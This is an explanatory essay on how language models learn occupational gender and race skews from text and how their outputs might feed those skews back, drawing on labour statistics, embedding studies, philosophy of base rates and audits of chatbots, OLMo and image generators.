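# Feedback loops in which AI outputs reinforce the occupational skews they learned

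## Occupational skews and how a language model learns them

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, in which nurses are mostly women and engineers are mostly men. People now use these models to write job advertisements, reference letters, résumés and career advice. Some of what the models write goes back online, where developers gather text to train later models. This could create a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change people's choices or how they are treated, and the changed world or text then shapes later outputs.

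Suppose a student called Maria, who is good at biology and mathematics, asks a chatbot which careers would suit her, and it ranks nursing and teaching above engineering. In the same week, a recruiter at an engineering firm asks the same model to draft an advertisement for a mechanical engineer, and the model writes that applicants should be "driven" and "competitive". Maria posts the advice on a forum for school-leavers, the firm puts the advertisement on a job board, and a web crawler later copies both pages. Each step is easy to imagine but harder to prove, because the chatbot might have given the same list to a boy with the same marks, Maria might ignore it, and two pages are a tiny part of a training set of billions.

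### Women's share of selected occupations

An occupational skew is the difference between a group's share of an occupation and its share of the whole workforce. The US figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual tables, the first of which is *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Women made up about 47% of all employed people in 2025, which is the baseline for the last column.

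| Occupation | Women's share, 2025 | Skew, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1% | +50 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | +40 |
| Accountants and auditors | 59.1% | +12 |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | −4 |
| Software developers | 20.3% | −27 |
| Mechanical engineers | 11.2% | −36 |
| Electricians | 3.5% | −44 |

(The 2025 averages leave out October, when a federal government shutdown stopped the data collection.)

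Everyday job titles are coarser than these categories. "Teacher" covers both preschool and kindergarten teachers, 97.1% of whom are women, and postsecondary teachers, 52.3% of whom are women. "Doctor" covers surgeons, 25.9% of whom are women, and most other physicians, 41.7% of whom are women. A model given only the word "teacher" therefore has no single official percentage to match.

Women's shares of occupations also change, though slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012), women were 61% of accountants and auditors and 82% of elementary and middle school teachers in 2011. The 2025 figures are 59.1% and 79.2%. Women were 14% of architects and engineers in 2011. The closest 2025 category, which also includes drafters and technicians, was 19.3% women. Text from 2011 is still on the web, and a model trained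 on it alongside newer text learns from text that reflects the labour market at different times.

Occupations are also skewed by race to a similar degree. Black workers made up 39.3% of nursing assistants in 2025, compared with about 12.9% of all nonagricultural workers, based on counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*. Software developers were 5.4% Black and 39.8% Asian, while nonagricultural workers overall were about 7.6% Asian.

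People have long disputed why the skews exist. Proposed causes include differences in what men and women prefer, discrimination by employers and colleagues, social norms about suitable work, and schooling that steers children early. The weight of each cause probably differs by occupation and country. We can study feedback loops without settling that dispute, because a loop could help maintain a skew whatever first produced it.

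### Pretraining, post-training and prompts

A chatbot's answer depends on two rounds of training and on the text that it receives at the moment of use.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this step over an enormous amount of text.

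A worked example shows why this procedure picks up occupational associations without anyone putting them in. Take the opening "The nurse picked up", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the training text continues it with "her" 80 times in 100 and with "his" the other 20. The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "her" the probability p, and "his" the rest, therefore pays on average

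−(0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)),

and this sum is smallest at p = 0.8. The model does best by matching the text. Real training never offers so clean a case, since few sentences recur often enough to count, and the model has to generalise from many sentences about nurses, wards, shifts and patients. The pull is the same, though: towards the proportions in the writing, which may or may not be the proportions in hospitals.

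The output also depends on how the software picks words from these probabilities. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, "her" appears in about 80% of completions. If it always picks the most probable word, "her" appears every time, even though the split in the training text is 80 to 20. A model can therefore produce text that is more skewed than its training data even when its probabilities match that data exactly.

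In post-training, developers tune the pretrained model further using example conversations, human judgments of which of two answers is better, or rewards for answers that pass some test. They can use this stage to counter stereotypes, for example by favoring answers that call a nurse of unstated gender "they". Post-training can also add new skews, since the people who write the examples and rate the answers have their own ideas about what a good reference letter sounds like. Tuning on one kind of request may not change how the model handles another, so a model that has stopped guessing pronouns may still choose different adjectives for a nurse and an engineer.

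The prompt is everything the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's message, the earlier conversation, and often hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. Maria's prompt may contain her first name and school subjects, so an association can run from a group to an occupation. The recruiter's prompt contains a job title but no person, so the association runs the other way, from the occupation to the words that usually describe the people in it. Tests that vary only the name will detect associations from group to occupation but not those from occupation to group.

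### What the word-embedding studies found

Researchers were measuring such associations in text well before chatbots came into general use. The simplest method is to count sentences in which an occupation appears with a gendered word. *Sexist textbooks* applies this method to 1,255 books from 34 countries. The researchers warn that the method is noisy because it counts "he went to the doctor" as a reference to a male doctor.

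Counting phrases can give a misleading picture of who does a job, because writers tend to leave the expected case unsaid. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "male nurse", which is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Similarly, "female quarterback" far outnumbers "male quarterback". Anyone who relied on those phrases alone would conclude that nursing is a more male occupation than playing quarterback.

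Word embeddings partly get around this. An embedding turns each word into a list of typically 300 numbers, which are its coordinates in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, as Arvind Narayanan explained in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*. A word's position depends on which words appear near it across a whole body of text. "Nurse" can end up near "she" because the two appear among similar words, even if they seldom appear side by side.

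Differences between points also carry meaning. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in a popular embedding that Google had trained on news articles, the same difference was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They then placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were furthest towards "she", while maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were furthest towards "he". US crowd workers who rated the machine-made analogies agreed that many of them reflected gender stereotypes. The embedding had learned these stereotypes even though professional journalists wrote much of its source text.

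The association could also appear between words that don't refer to gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the researchers' measure, gender accounted for 67% of its link to the softball end of the softball-football scale. Removing names and pronouns from a text would leave such a link in place.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described a hypothetical example of the suspected feedback loop. A search engine uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science doctoral students, and two of the pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the embedding places programming terms nearer to male names, the search engine would rank John's page higher, fewer people would find Mary's, and the gender gap in the field would widen. The researchers did not measure any such effect.

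In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that the result did not depend on news text. They tested a widely used statistical model trained on ordinary web pages and found a range of biases that psychologists had already documented with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words such as "female" and "family".

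Neither result settles whether the text reflects the workforce or people's beliefs about it. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared embeddings with US census data. They measured each occupation's lean towards women as its distance from an average of words for men minus its distance from an average of words for women. This lean rose with women's share of the occupation, which explained about 46% of the variation in the news embedding (r² = .46). Occupations near an even split showed no measurable lean. Separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990 gave much the same relationship, and the average lean towards men shrank as women entered more occupations after the 1950s.

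Garg and colleagues also compared the embedding with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. On the occupations for which they had both measures, the ratings matched the embedding better than the census did, with an r² of .66 against .41. When both were in one regression, the ratings still predicted the embedding's lean (p < 10⁻⁵), but the census shares were no longer a statistically significant predictor (p > .2). The text seems to follow what people think about occupations more closely than it follows who works in them.

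That finding deserves some caution. The ratings and census shares are strongly correlated, so the regression cannot rule out a separate effect of the real proportions. Garg and colleagues also note that US crowd workers may not represent the US population. Still, the finding means that a model could reproduce its training data without reproducing the labour statistics.

British data give a comparable result. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) took 62 occupations from the UK's official statistics and compared each one's gender association in an embedding with its actual ratio of men to women. The correlation was 0.57, clear but far from one to one. The evidence for other languages is less direct. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* measured broader associations, such as men with careers and women with family, in 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web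 text. These associations were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries.

These studies are now dated, and their methods had weaknesses. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes the usual practice of using short word lists and small samples, often with no neutral words for comparison. It also points out that how often text mentions something doesn't show how common it is, since people mention heads more often than kidneys but have more kidneys than heads. These older embeddings also give "nurse" one fixed position, whether the sentence is about a hospital or a nurse shark. Current language models compute each word's representation from its context, and they also go through post-training. So although the embedding results are good evidence about what the text contains, the behavior of today's chatbots has to be measured separately.

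### Agentic and communal language

A text can show an occupational skew without ever mentioning a group. Psychologists distinguish agentic language, words for leading and achieving that are stereotypically associated with men, from communal language, words for warmth and helping that are stereotypically associated with women. A reference letter could truthfully praise the same person in agentic terms ("Lee took charge of a failing project and beat every target") or in communal terms ("Lee was kind to patients and always ready to help a colleague").

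Praise can cause harm when different groups receive different kinds. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that associating women with even a flattering word can lead to discrimination if it weakens their association with words such as "professional". The flattering words associated with women also change over time. In the embeddings of Garg and colleagues, the adjectives closest to women included "charming" and "delicate" in 1910 and "maternal" and "caring" in 1990.

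The two vocabularies are better counted separately than treated as opposite ends of one scale. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes a study of online text that placed 20 social categories, among them professionals, Christians and the unemployed, on separate scales for warmth and competence. An influential theory of stereotypes had predicted that the two would be unrelated or negatively correlated, but in the text they were positively correlated. Although competence is not quite the same as agency, the result suggests that a letter rich in warm words may be just as rich in words about achievement.

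### Which groups the evidence covers

Most research on occupational skews in language models concerns gender. The smaller body of work on race often uses cruder measurements. Garg and colleagues, for instance, used surnames to stand for ethnic groups. In their embedding, "professor", "scientist" and "physicist" were among the occupations closest to Asian surnames, and "housekeeper" and "janitor" were among those closest to Hispanic surnames, in line with familiar stereotypes. But "smith" was the closest occupation to White surnames because Smith is itself one of those surnames, so they had to drop the word from their regressions.

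Most studies also treat gender as binary. Garg and colleagues acknowledge non-binary categories but limit themselves to men and women for what they call technical reasons. The official US occupational table, used as a benchmark, similarly gives one percentage for women and leaves the remainder to be read as men. It lists the shares of women and of Black workers in separate columns, with no figure for Black women, so it can't be used to check how a model represents nursing assistants by gender and race together.

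## Mirroring and the accuracy defence

Researchers use labour statistics as a standard for what a language model writes about occupations. Mirroring means representing groups in occupations in the same proportions as labour statistics or training data. If women are 20% of software developers, a model that mirrors the statistics makes about 20 of every 100 fictional developers women. A model that makes only five of them women is exaggerating the skew. The accuracy defence is the argument that models should mirror because mirroring represents the world as it is.

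### Reflecting or correcting

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them. The researchers studied the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without post-training. It was then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They gave it openings such as "The woman works as a", sometimes adding an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, or using a first name instead. They collected 396,000 completions and matched 44 of the model's 50 most frequent jobs to US labour figures for 2019.

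GPT-2's gender shares were fairly close to the real ones, and where they differed, the model was usually less skewed than the workforce. It overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in occupations where women held under a quarter of the jobs, and understated it by 6.5 points where they held over three quarters. The researchers suggested that the training text might contain many exceptional cases, which would fit the earlier finding that "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse".

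Kirk and colleagues were sure that a model should not worsen existing occupational biases, but they left open whether it should reflect the workforce or correct for its skews. GPT-2 is long obsolete, and these numbers are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the researchers had to decide what the model was supposed to reflect before they could measure anything, and anyone who recommends mirroring must make the same decision.

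### Which proportions count

One decision is which country's workforce figures to use. Kirk and colleagues chose US figures because US sources made up most of GPT-2's training material, and because they found no other major country with data by gender, ethnicity and detailed job. They acknowledge that this makes their standard US-centric. A teacher in Nairobi who asks for a story about an engineer has no obvious reason to want the character to reflect the US workforce.

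The year of the comparison data matters too. The researchers preferred 2019 to 2020 because the pandemic had affected the later figures. The shares also change over longer periods, so a model that matched the 2011 figure for women in US engineering would now exaggerate the skew.

The definition of mirroring also covers outputs that match either the workforce or the training text, and the embedding studies suggest that these two can differ. Only a match with the workforce can support the accuracy defence, because that defence is based on how the world is, not on how people write about it.

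Finally, a model can match the share of a job's workers who belong to a group, such as the share of nurses who are women, without matching the share of that group who do the job, such as the share of women who are nurses. GPT-2 did well on the first and badly on the second. About 11% of the jobs it gave to women were nursing jobs, while about 4% of American working women were nurses. Its five most common jobs for women made up 41% of the total, compared with 17% for the five most common in the US data. GPT-2 therefore understated segregation within individual jobs but exaggerated it in the range of jobs it gave to women. The researchers considered this narrow range the real bias, since receptionists and maids are in fact mostly women.

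### Three tasks and one hundred stories

Even with the country, year, source and direction fixed, "be accurate" asks for different things in different tasks.

A user may ask a model for an occupation's gender share. Women made up 11.2% of US mechanical engineers in 2025, so a model that replies "about half" is wrong. A user may instead ask it to invent a typical worker, as in "write a story about a mechanical engineer". The story can't be right or wrong about its engineer, because the engineer isn't real. Or a user may ask it to judge a particular person, as Maria does when she asks which careers would suit her. That answer can be right or wrong, but its accuracy depends on facts about Maria.

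The hardest case to assess is when a model invents a worker. Suppose an occupation is 80% men and a model writes 100 stories, each about one worker in that occupation. If the model always picks the likeliest gender, all 100 stories feature men. If it picks each gender in proportion to its share of the occupation, about 80 do, though chance will usually put the number between 72 and 88. If it represents men and women equally, 50 do.

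Which of these is accurate? As a picture of the workforce, 80 is exactly right, 100 is wrong by 20 points and 50 is wrong by 30. But suppose we treat each story as a guess at the gender of a worker picked at random from the occupation. A model that always writes about a man guesses correctly 80% of the time. A model that picks in proportion is correct when the character and the worker are both men or both women, which happens with probability

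0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

or 68% of the time. Parity gives 50%. By this test the most accurate model is the one that never writes about a woman. Someone who wants 80 men in 100 stories has to explain why the picture is the right test and the guess is not, and an appeal to accuracy can't settle that, because both are tests of accuracy.

Most users will also see only one story, and a single story can't be 80% male. The proportion exists only across the outputs that many people receive, and hardly anyone but a researcher or the developer would count it. A reader who gets a story about a woman hasn't learned anything false about the occupation.

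For some requests, 80 is plainly the right number. A company testing its pension software might ask for 100 realistic employee records, and a parity set would give it the wrong mix. A school that used dozens of generated stories to show pupils what the job is like might also mislead them with parity, since a girl could finish the course unaware that most of her colleagues would be men. The case for mirroring is strongest when someone will use the whole set as a sample.

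### The premises of the accuracy defence

Set out in steps, the accuracy defence runs as follows:

1. The skew is a fact. In our example, 80% of the people in the occupation are men.
2. A model should represent facts accurately.
3. A portrayal of a worker in the occupation represents that fact.

It follows that about 80% of the workers a model portrays should be men.

The accuracy defence works when a user asks what share of an occupation a group makes up, because the model's answer is a factual claim. A developer who trained the model to give a more encouraging number would be training it to mislead people, including those who want to reduce the skew and need to know how large it is.

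When a model invents a worker, the skew is still a fact, but it is doubtful that the portrayal represents it. A character in a story also has an age, a home town and a family, and nobody expects a model to match the national distribution of each. If only gender has to match, something besides accuracy must explain why. Some departures would mislead readers whatever the feature. For example, a series of stories in which most surgeons were 19 would give a false idea of surgery. But a story about a female mechanical engineer is realistic, because about one mechanical engineer in nine is a woman.

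When the task is to judge a particular person, the demand for accuracy counts against mirroring. The model should be accurate about Maria, and the information it has about her is that she is good at biology and mathematics. Few mechanical engineers are women, but that is a fact about mechanical engineers as a group. To use it in judging Maria, a defender of mirroring must also claim that statistics about a group are evidence about its members.

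Someone might also object that the skew exists partly because people keep portraying it. Unlike the dispute over applying group statistics to individuals, this objection depends on evidence of a feedback loop.

### Base rates and the particular person

A base rate is how common something is in a group. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, uses an example from a CIA manual to show why ignoring base rates leads to mistakes. A pilot reports that the fighter that attacked him was Cambodian. Tests show that he identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Of every 100 fighters he meets, he will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So when he says "Cambodian", he is right 12 times out of 29, or 41%. Most people who hear the problem guess well over 50%.

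Gendler then applies the same reasoning to people. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its attendants were Black. Gendler argues that whatever the woman did wrong, she doesn't seem to have neglected the base rate. Gendler's "sad conclusion" is that a society structured by race seems to make it impossible to be both rational and fair. People can ignore the statistics and reason worse, or they can absorb them and then work to resist the associations that follow.

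Part of this dilemma concerns human psychology. Gendler's evidence includes experiments in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black student than after talking to a white one. A language model doesn't obviously suffer such effects. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that even people can avoid them, because not everything they have absorbed is active in their minds at every moment. A model could likewise give the right figure for women in engineering when asked, and leave it out of its advice to Maria.

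The warning that ignoring base rates makes predictions worse does carry over, but how much worse depends on the other evidence. If the pilot were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, his report of a Cambodian plane would be correct about 95% of the time, despite the same base rate. When the evidence about the individual is conclusive, the base rate has no effect. Cao and Banaji's *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* gives the example of Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. With no other information, base rates favour Jonathan as the doctor, while fairness favours neither. Once we learn who the doctor is, neither principle matters. A résumé that lists a degree and ten years of work is closer to that situation than to the pilot's glimpse of a plane at twilight.

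People also easily pick the wrong statistic when guessing a woman's job. Most registered nurses in the US are women, but only about 4% of working women are nurses, so guessing that a woman is a nurse would nearly always be wrong. We also can't tell from either figure whether Maria would make a better nurse than engineer. For that we would need to know how people with her marks and interests fare in each job.

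Gardiner makes a related point in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* about which group's base rate to use. A consultant knows that almost every woman at a firm is an administrative assistant, and assumes that a woman in the corridor is one. But she may also be older, wearing a business suit and leaving a private office, and each of these facts puts her in a group with a different base rate. At the Cosmos Club, the attendants all wore uniforms, while Franklin was 80 years old and not in uniform. On Gardiner's account, the woman who took him for an attendant reasoned badly by ordinary standards, because she fixed on his race and ignored better evidence in plain view.

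### Whether moral stakes change what one may believe

Some philosophers defend moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations, as well as the evidence, can affect whether a belief is justified. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu imagines a club like Franklin's on a night with 500 guests, five of whom are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. The chance that a given Black man there is on the staff is 50 in 55, or about 91%. Basu thinks it would still be wrong to believe that he is staff, even though most of us would believe that it will rain if the forecast gave a 90% chance.

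Basu argues that how much evidence we need depends on what is at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for someone who merely dislikes them, but not for someone with a deadly allergy. Beliefs about people carry an extra risk because, in Basu's view, we can wrong someone just by what we believe about them, even if we never act on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that this can happen even when the racist's belief fits the evidence. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues instead that the fault in reasoning from a statistic to an individual is failing to keep in mind that the individual may be an exception. Moss applies this to hedged beliefs too, so "she is probably an assistant" can be at fault as well as "she is an assistant".

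Gardiner objects that moral encroachment can forbid the better-supported of two beliefs. Most people have brown eyes, so we may believe that a randomly chosen person probably does. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so the same belief about a randomly chosen prisoner has even more support. But the belief about the prisoner concerns imprisonment and race, which raises the moral stakes, so we might have to give it up. *Morality Does Not Encroach* argues more generally that moral and epistemic demands on belief cannot be fully reconciled.

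Gardiner argues instead that the outright belief goes beyond the evidence, whatever the stakes. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. When a statistic is all we have, Gardiner allows a tentative belief that we drop as soon as we learn more.

Gardiner also warns against refusing to apply statistics to individuals at all. If Ali is the first in her family to go to college and becomes a professor, knowing how unlikely this was helps us understand her achievement better. Similarly, it could help Maria to hear that most of her colleagues in engineering would be men, as long as the chatbot doesn't rank engineering lower because of it.

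A different reply to Gendler denies that rationality requires us to match our beliefs to the statistics. Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, imagine a survey of 500 women who work at universities, 150 of them faculty and 350 administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at a university, and estimate how likely she is to be on the faculty. They point out that your estimate should depend on what you believed before the survey as well as on its results. They represent those earlier beliefs as imaginary encounters, which are added to the real ones. Someone who starts with the equivalent of one faculty member and one assistant ends up at 151 out of 502, or about 30%, which matches the survey. Someone who thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her might start with 300 faculty members and 100 assistants, and end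 up at 450 out of 900, or 50%, without breaking any rule of probability.

This shows that 30% is not the only rational answer, but it is of limited use against good labour statistics. If the survey had covered 5,000 women with the same split, the cautious person would estimate 1,800 out of 5,400, or 33%. Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence will outweigh any such starting point. They also see a moral problem with too much reluctance, since refusing to suppose that a woman is an administrative assistant can imply something is wrong with being one. The same applies to nursing, which may be an excellent choice for Maria.

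Developers can decide what a model should do without settling this dispute. The philosophers disagree about whether morality affects what counts as enough evidence for a belief. But ranking careers for Maria or rejecting an applicant is an action that affects someone, and people who keep morality out of the standards for belief can still apply it to actions. Neither Basu nor Gardiner would let a model write that a woman is an administrative assistant when its only evidence is her name and the make-up of her firm.

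## How model outputs compare with labour statistics

The workers a model invents can mirror, exaggerate, flatten or reverse an occupation's real skew. If women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation, a model that writes about women in 35 of every 100 stories would flatten the skew, and one that writes about women in 70 would reverse it. If such stories influence readers at all, exaggerating a skew should strengthen it over time, while flattening or reversing it should weaken it.

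The share of women a model writes into a job and the way it describes them need separate measures, because one can improve while the other gets worse. A model could make half the engineers in its stories women and still describe the women as patient and the men as brilliant.

### Chatbots from 2023 onwards

Early chatbots exaggerated the gender skews of occupations. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models published that year sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where the pronoun could refer to either person, and asked who was late. The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he". The models' answers mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time.

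When the sentence named the doctor as Mary and the nurse as John, the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time, despite the stereotype. Without names, their choices followed people's beliefs about jobs more closely than they did official statistics, and were more skewed than either. Garg and colleagues had found that word embeddings were similarly closer to people's beliefs. But the four models tested here are now obsolete, and working out whom a pronoun refers to is a different task from inventing a person.

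Later chatbots gave a very different result on that second task. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. On average, all three models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than US labour statistics would predict. GPT-3.5 still wrote about few women in many male-dominated occupations, whereas GPT-4o-mini more often made women the majority.

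Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately increased the number of women. If so, the developers don't seem to have aimed for equal numbers, because the increase exaggerated the skew in occupations where women were already the majority. It also reversed the skew in many male-dominated occupations, but women's share hardly changed among plumbers, carpenters, technicians and janitors, who remained mostly men. Non-binary people were almost absent. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 produced none in any occupation, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63.

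### OLMo at successive stages of training

Outsiders can't see when such a shift happens in a commercial chatbot, because they have no access to its training data or to earlier versions of the model. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because the institute releases both.

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined Dolma, the text collection used to pretrain the first OLMo models. For each of 220 occupations, it counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title, using up to 100,000 documents per occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned towards women in Dolma, and most occupations had a lower female share there than in the US workforce. Women appeared even less often in the output of the pretrained model, OLMo 7B, than in Dolma. A version tuned on example answers came closer to the workforce,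 with a slight lean towards women. After further tuning on AI-generated judgments of which answers were better, the model's output had a female majority in most occupations.

Thaler and colleagues also scored how far each set of texts was from an even split between men and women, where 0 means 50–50 and 0.25 means 75–25. The average score was 0.25 for Dolma, 0.35 for the pretrained model, and 0.21 and 0.25 for the two tuned versions. Dolma and the last version therefore had the same score, although one leaned towards men and the other towards women. The score doesn't show this reversal, nor does it show that manual jobs gained the fewest women and remained the most male relative to other jobs.

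Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four stages of training. The base model had only been pretrained. The three later versions came from successive steps of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check.

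The researchers asked each version for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, including carpenter, engineer, doctor, nurse and secretary. Each prompt gave the person's occupation and whether they had gone to university. The researchers also stated the person's gender in the prompts for 9,600 stories, and for another 9,600 they told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. A separate language model then labelled the gender of the main character. In a test on the stories with a stated gender, its labels were right 90.5% of the time.

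When the model had to choose, each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character relative to the base model. Odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, so in a group of 40 women and 60 men, the odds of picking a woman are 0.67. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises those odds to 2.09, or about 68 women in 100. The last two columns below apply the measured ratios to two imaginary occupations.

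| Stage | Odds ratio against the base model (95% interval) | Women per 100 if the base model gave 40 | Women per 100 if the base model gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | 61 | 4.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | 65 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | 68 | 6.0 |

The table shows how women can become much more common overall while the most male jobs stay male. In the actual results, OLMo 3 gave women a larger share than the 2025 US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened with each stage. The order of the occupations persisted, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and mechanics and carpenters the least likely. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

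Whether OLMo 3 exaggerates a gender skew depends on the occupation. Overrepresenting women reduces or reverses a skew towards men, but exaggerates the skew in nursing, where 87% of workers are already women. Women make up a larger share of scientists in the stories than in the workforce, but a reader would still learn that nurses are women and carpenters are men.

It is less certain that every stage contributed. The intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so the rises after supervised fine-tuning could be partly due to chance. The largest jump, from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, might come partly from a change of prompt. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a story, because a base model continues text rather than following instructions, and gave the later versions a direct request.

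Even before post-training, OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations Gadhia and colleagues first considered. The first OLMo base model did the opposite. Both the training data and the prompts differed. Thaler and colleagues prompted the earlier model with openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", whereas Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story about someone's background, aspirations and challenges. Asking for that kind of story may lead models to write about women more often.

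Sampling settings also had some effect. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 wrote about women less often at higher temperatures, which make it pick less probable words more often. This fits the earlier point that favouring the likeliest word exaggerates a model's existing skew. In the first OLMo models, though, the sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

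### Why the fine-tuning data does not explain the shift

One explanation may be that the example answers used in fine-tuning mentioned more women than men. Gadhia and colleagues checked this in the dataset for OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning, which has about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs", which is 7.7% more than the 2,239,724 male words.

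The surplus amounts to a split of only about 52 to 48. A model that simply copied that split would make about half its nurses and secretaries women, far below women's actual share of those jobs, but OLMo 3 exceeded that share. The count also includes many words unrelated to work, such as "queen" and "grandmother".

In the fine-tuning dataset, mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male, with caring and secretarial jobs as the main exceptions. If OLMo 3 had learned from these mentions who does which job, it should have written about fewer women after fine-tuning, not more. The dataset also could not directly explain any further rise in the later stages, which used other training material.

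The check was incomplete because the researchers labelled the gender of occupations only in the users' requests. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce the answers, which might have featured more women. The shift could also come from a small group of examples, such as stories about invented people, that would not show up in total word counts. The cause is still unknown, and a developer who balanced the number of male and female words in a dataset could not assume that the model's characters would be balanced too.

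### Scripts, other languages and images

The shift towards women does not extend to everything models write. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and then asked the models for media content, such as a film or podcast script, about a person from one of the four countries performing each role.

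When the researchers asked directly, the models' answers followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models that developers had not adapted to a particular country. Men were much more common in the media content that the same five models generated. Averaged over all 22 roles, the direct answers implied that men did 44% of the work, but 66% of the characters were men. For cooks, men's share was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the media content. The percentages for direct answers are approximate, because the researchers converted them from replies such as "most often done by men". Studies of film and television have found about three men for every woman, so the models may have learned this skew from scripts.

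The shift towards men also depended on the language of the prompts. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not statistically significant in English, so an audit conducted only in English would have missed most of it. Compared with English, the shift was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but it was absent in Hausa.

One model, UlizaLlama3, shifted towards women instead. Its developers had tuned it on Swahili conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. Another model with the same architecture, adapted in a similar way, shifted towards men, which suggests that the content of the tuning data caused the difference.

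These comparisons are mainly with people's perceptions, because detailed labour statistics were not available for Kenya or Nigeria. In the US, survey responses closely matched the official figures across the 12 occupations (r = 0.95), although only 30 people took part. In India the match was weaker (r = 0.42), perhaps because official surveys undercount women in informal work. We therefore can't say exactly how far the scripts depart from the workforce in every country.

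The study also shows that a model may not mirror the workforce even when told to. Kazemi and colleagues added an instruction to match the actual demographics of people in the role, but this brought no reliable improvement. An instruction to include balanced representation pushed nearly every model too far towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, meaning its characters' genders now ran somewhat against local perceptions of who does which job.

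Image generators overrepresent men relative to labour statistics. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and used face-analysis software to label each person's gender. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Women's share was lower than in US labour figures for 2023 by an average of 27 percentage points in the oldest version, 28 in the second, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest.

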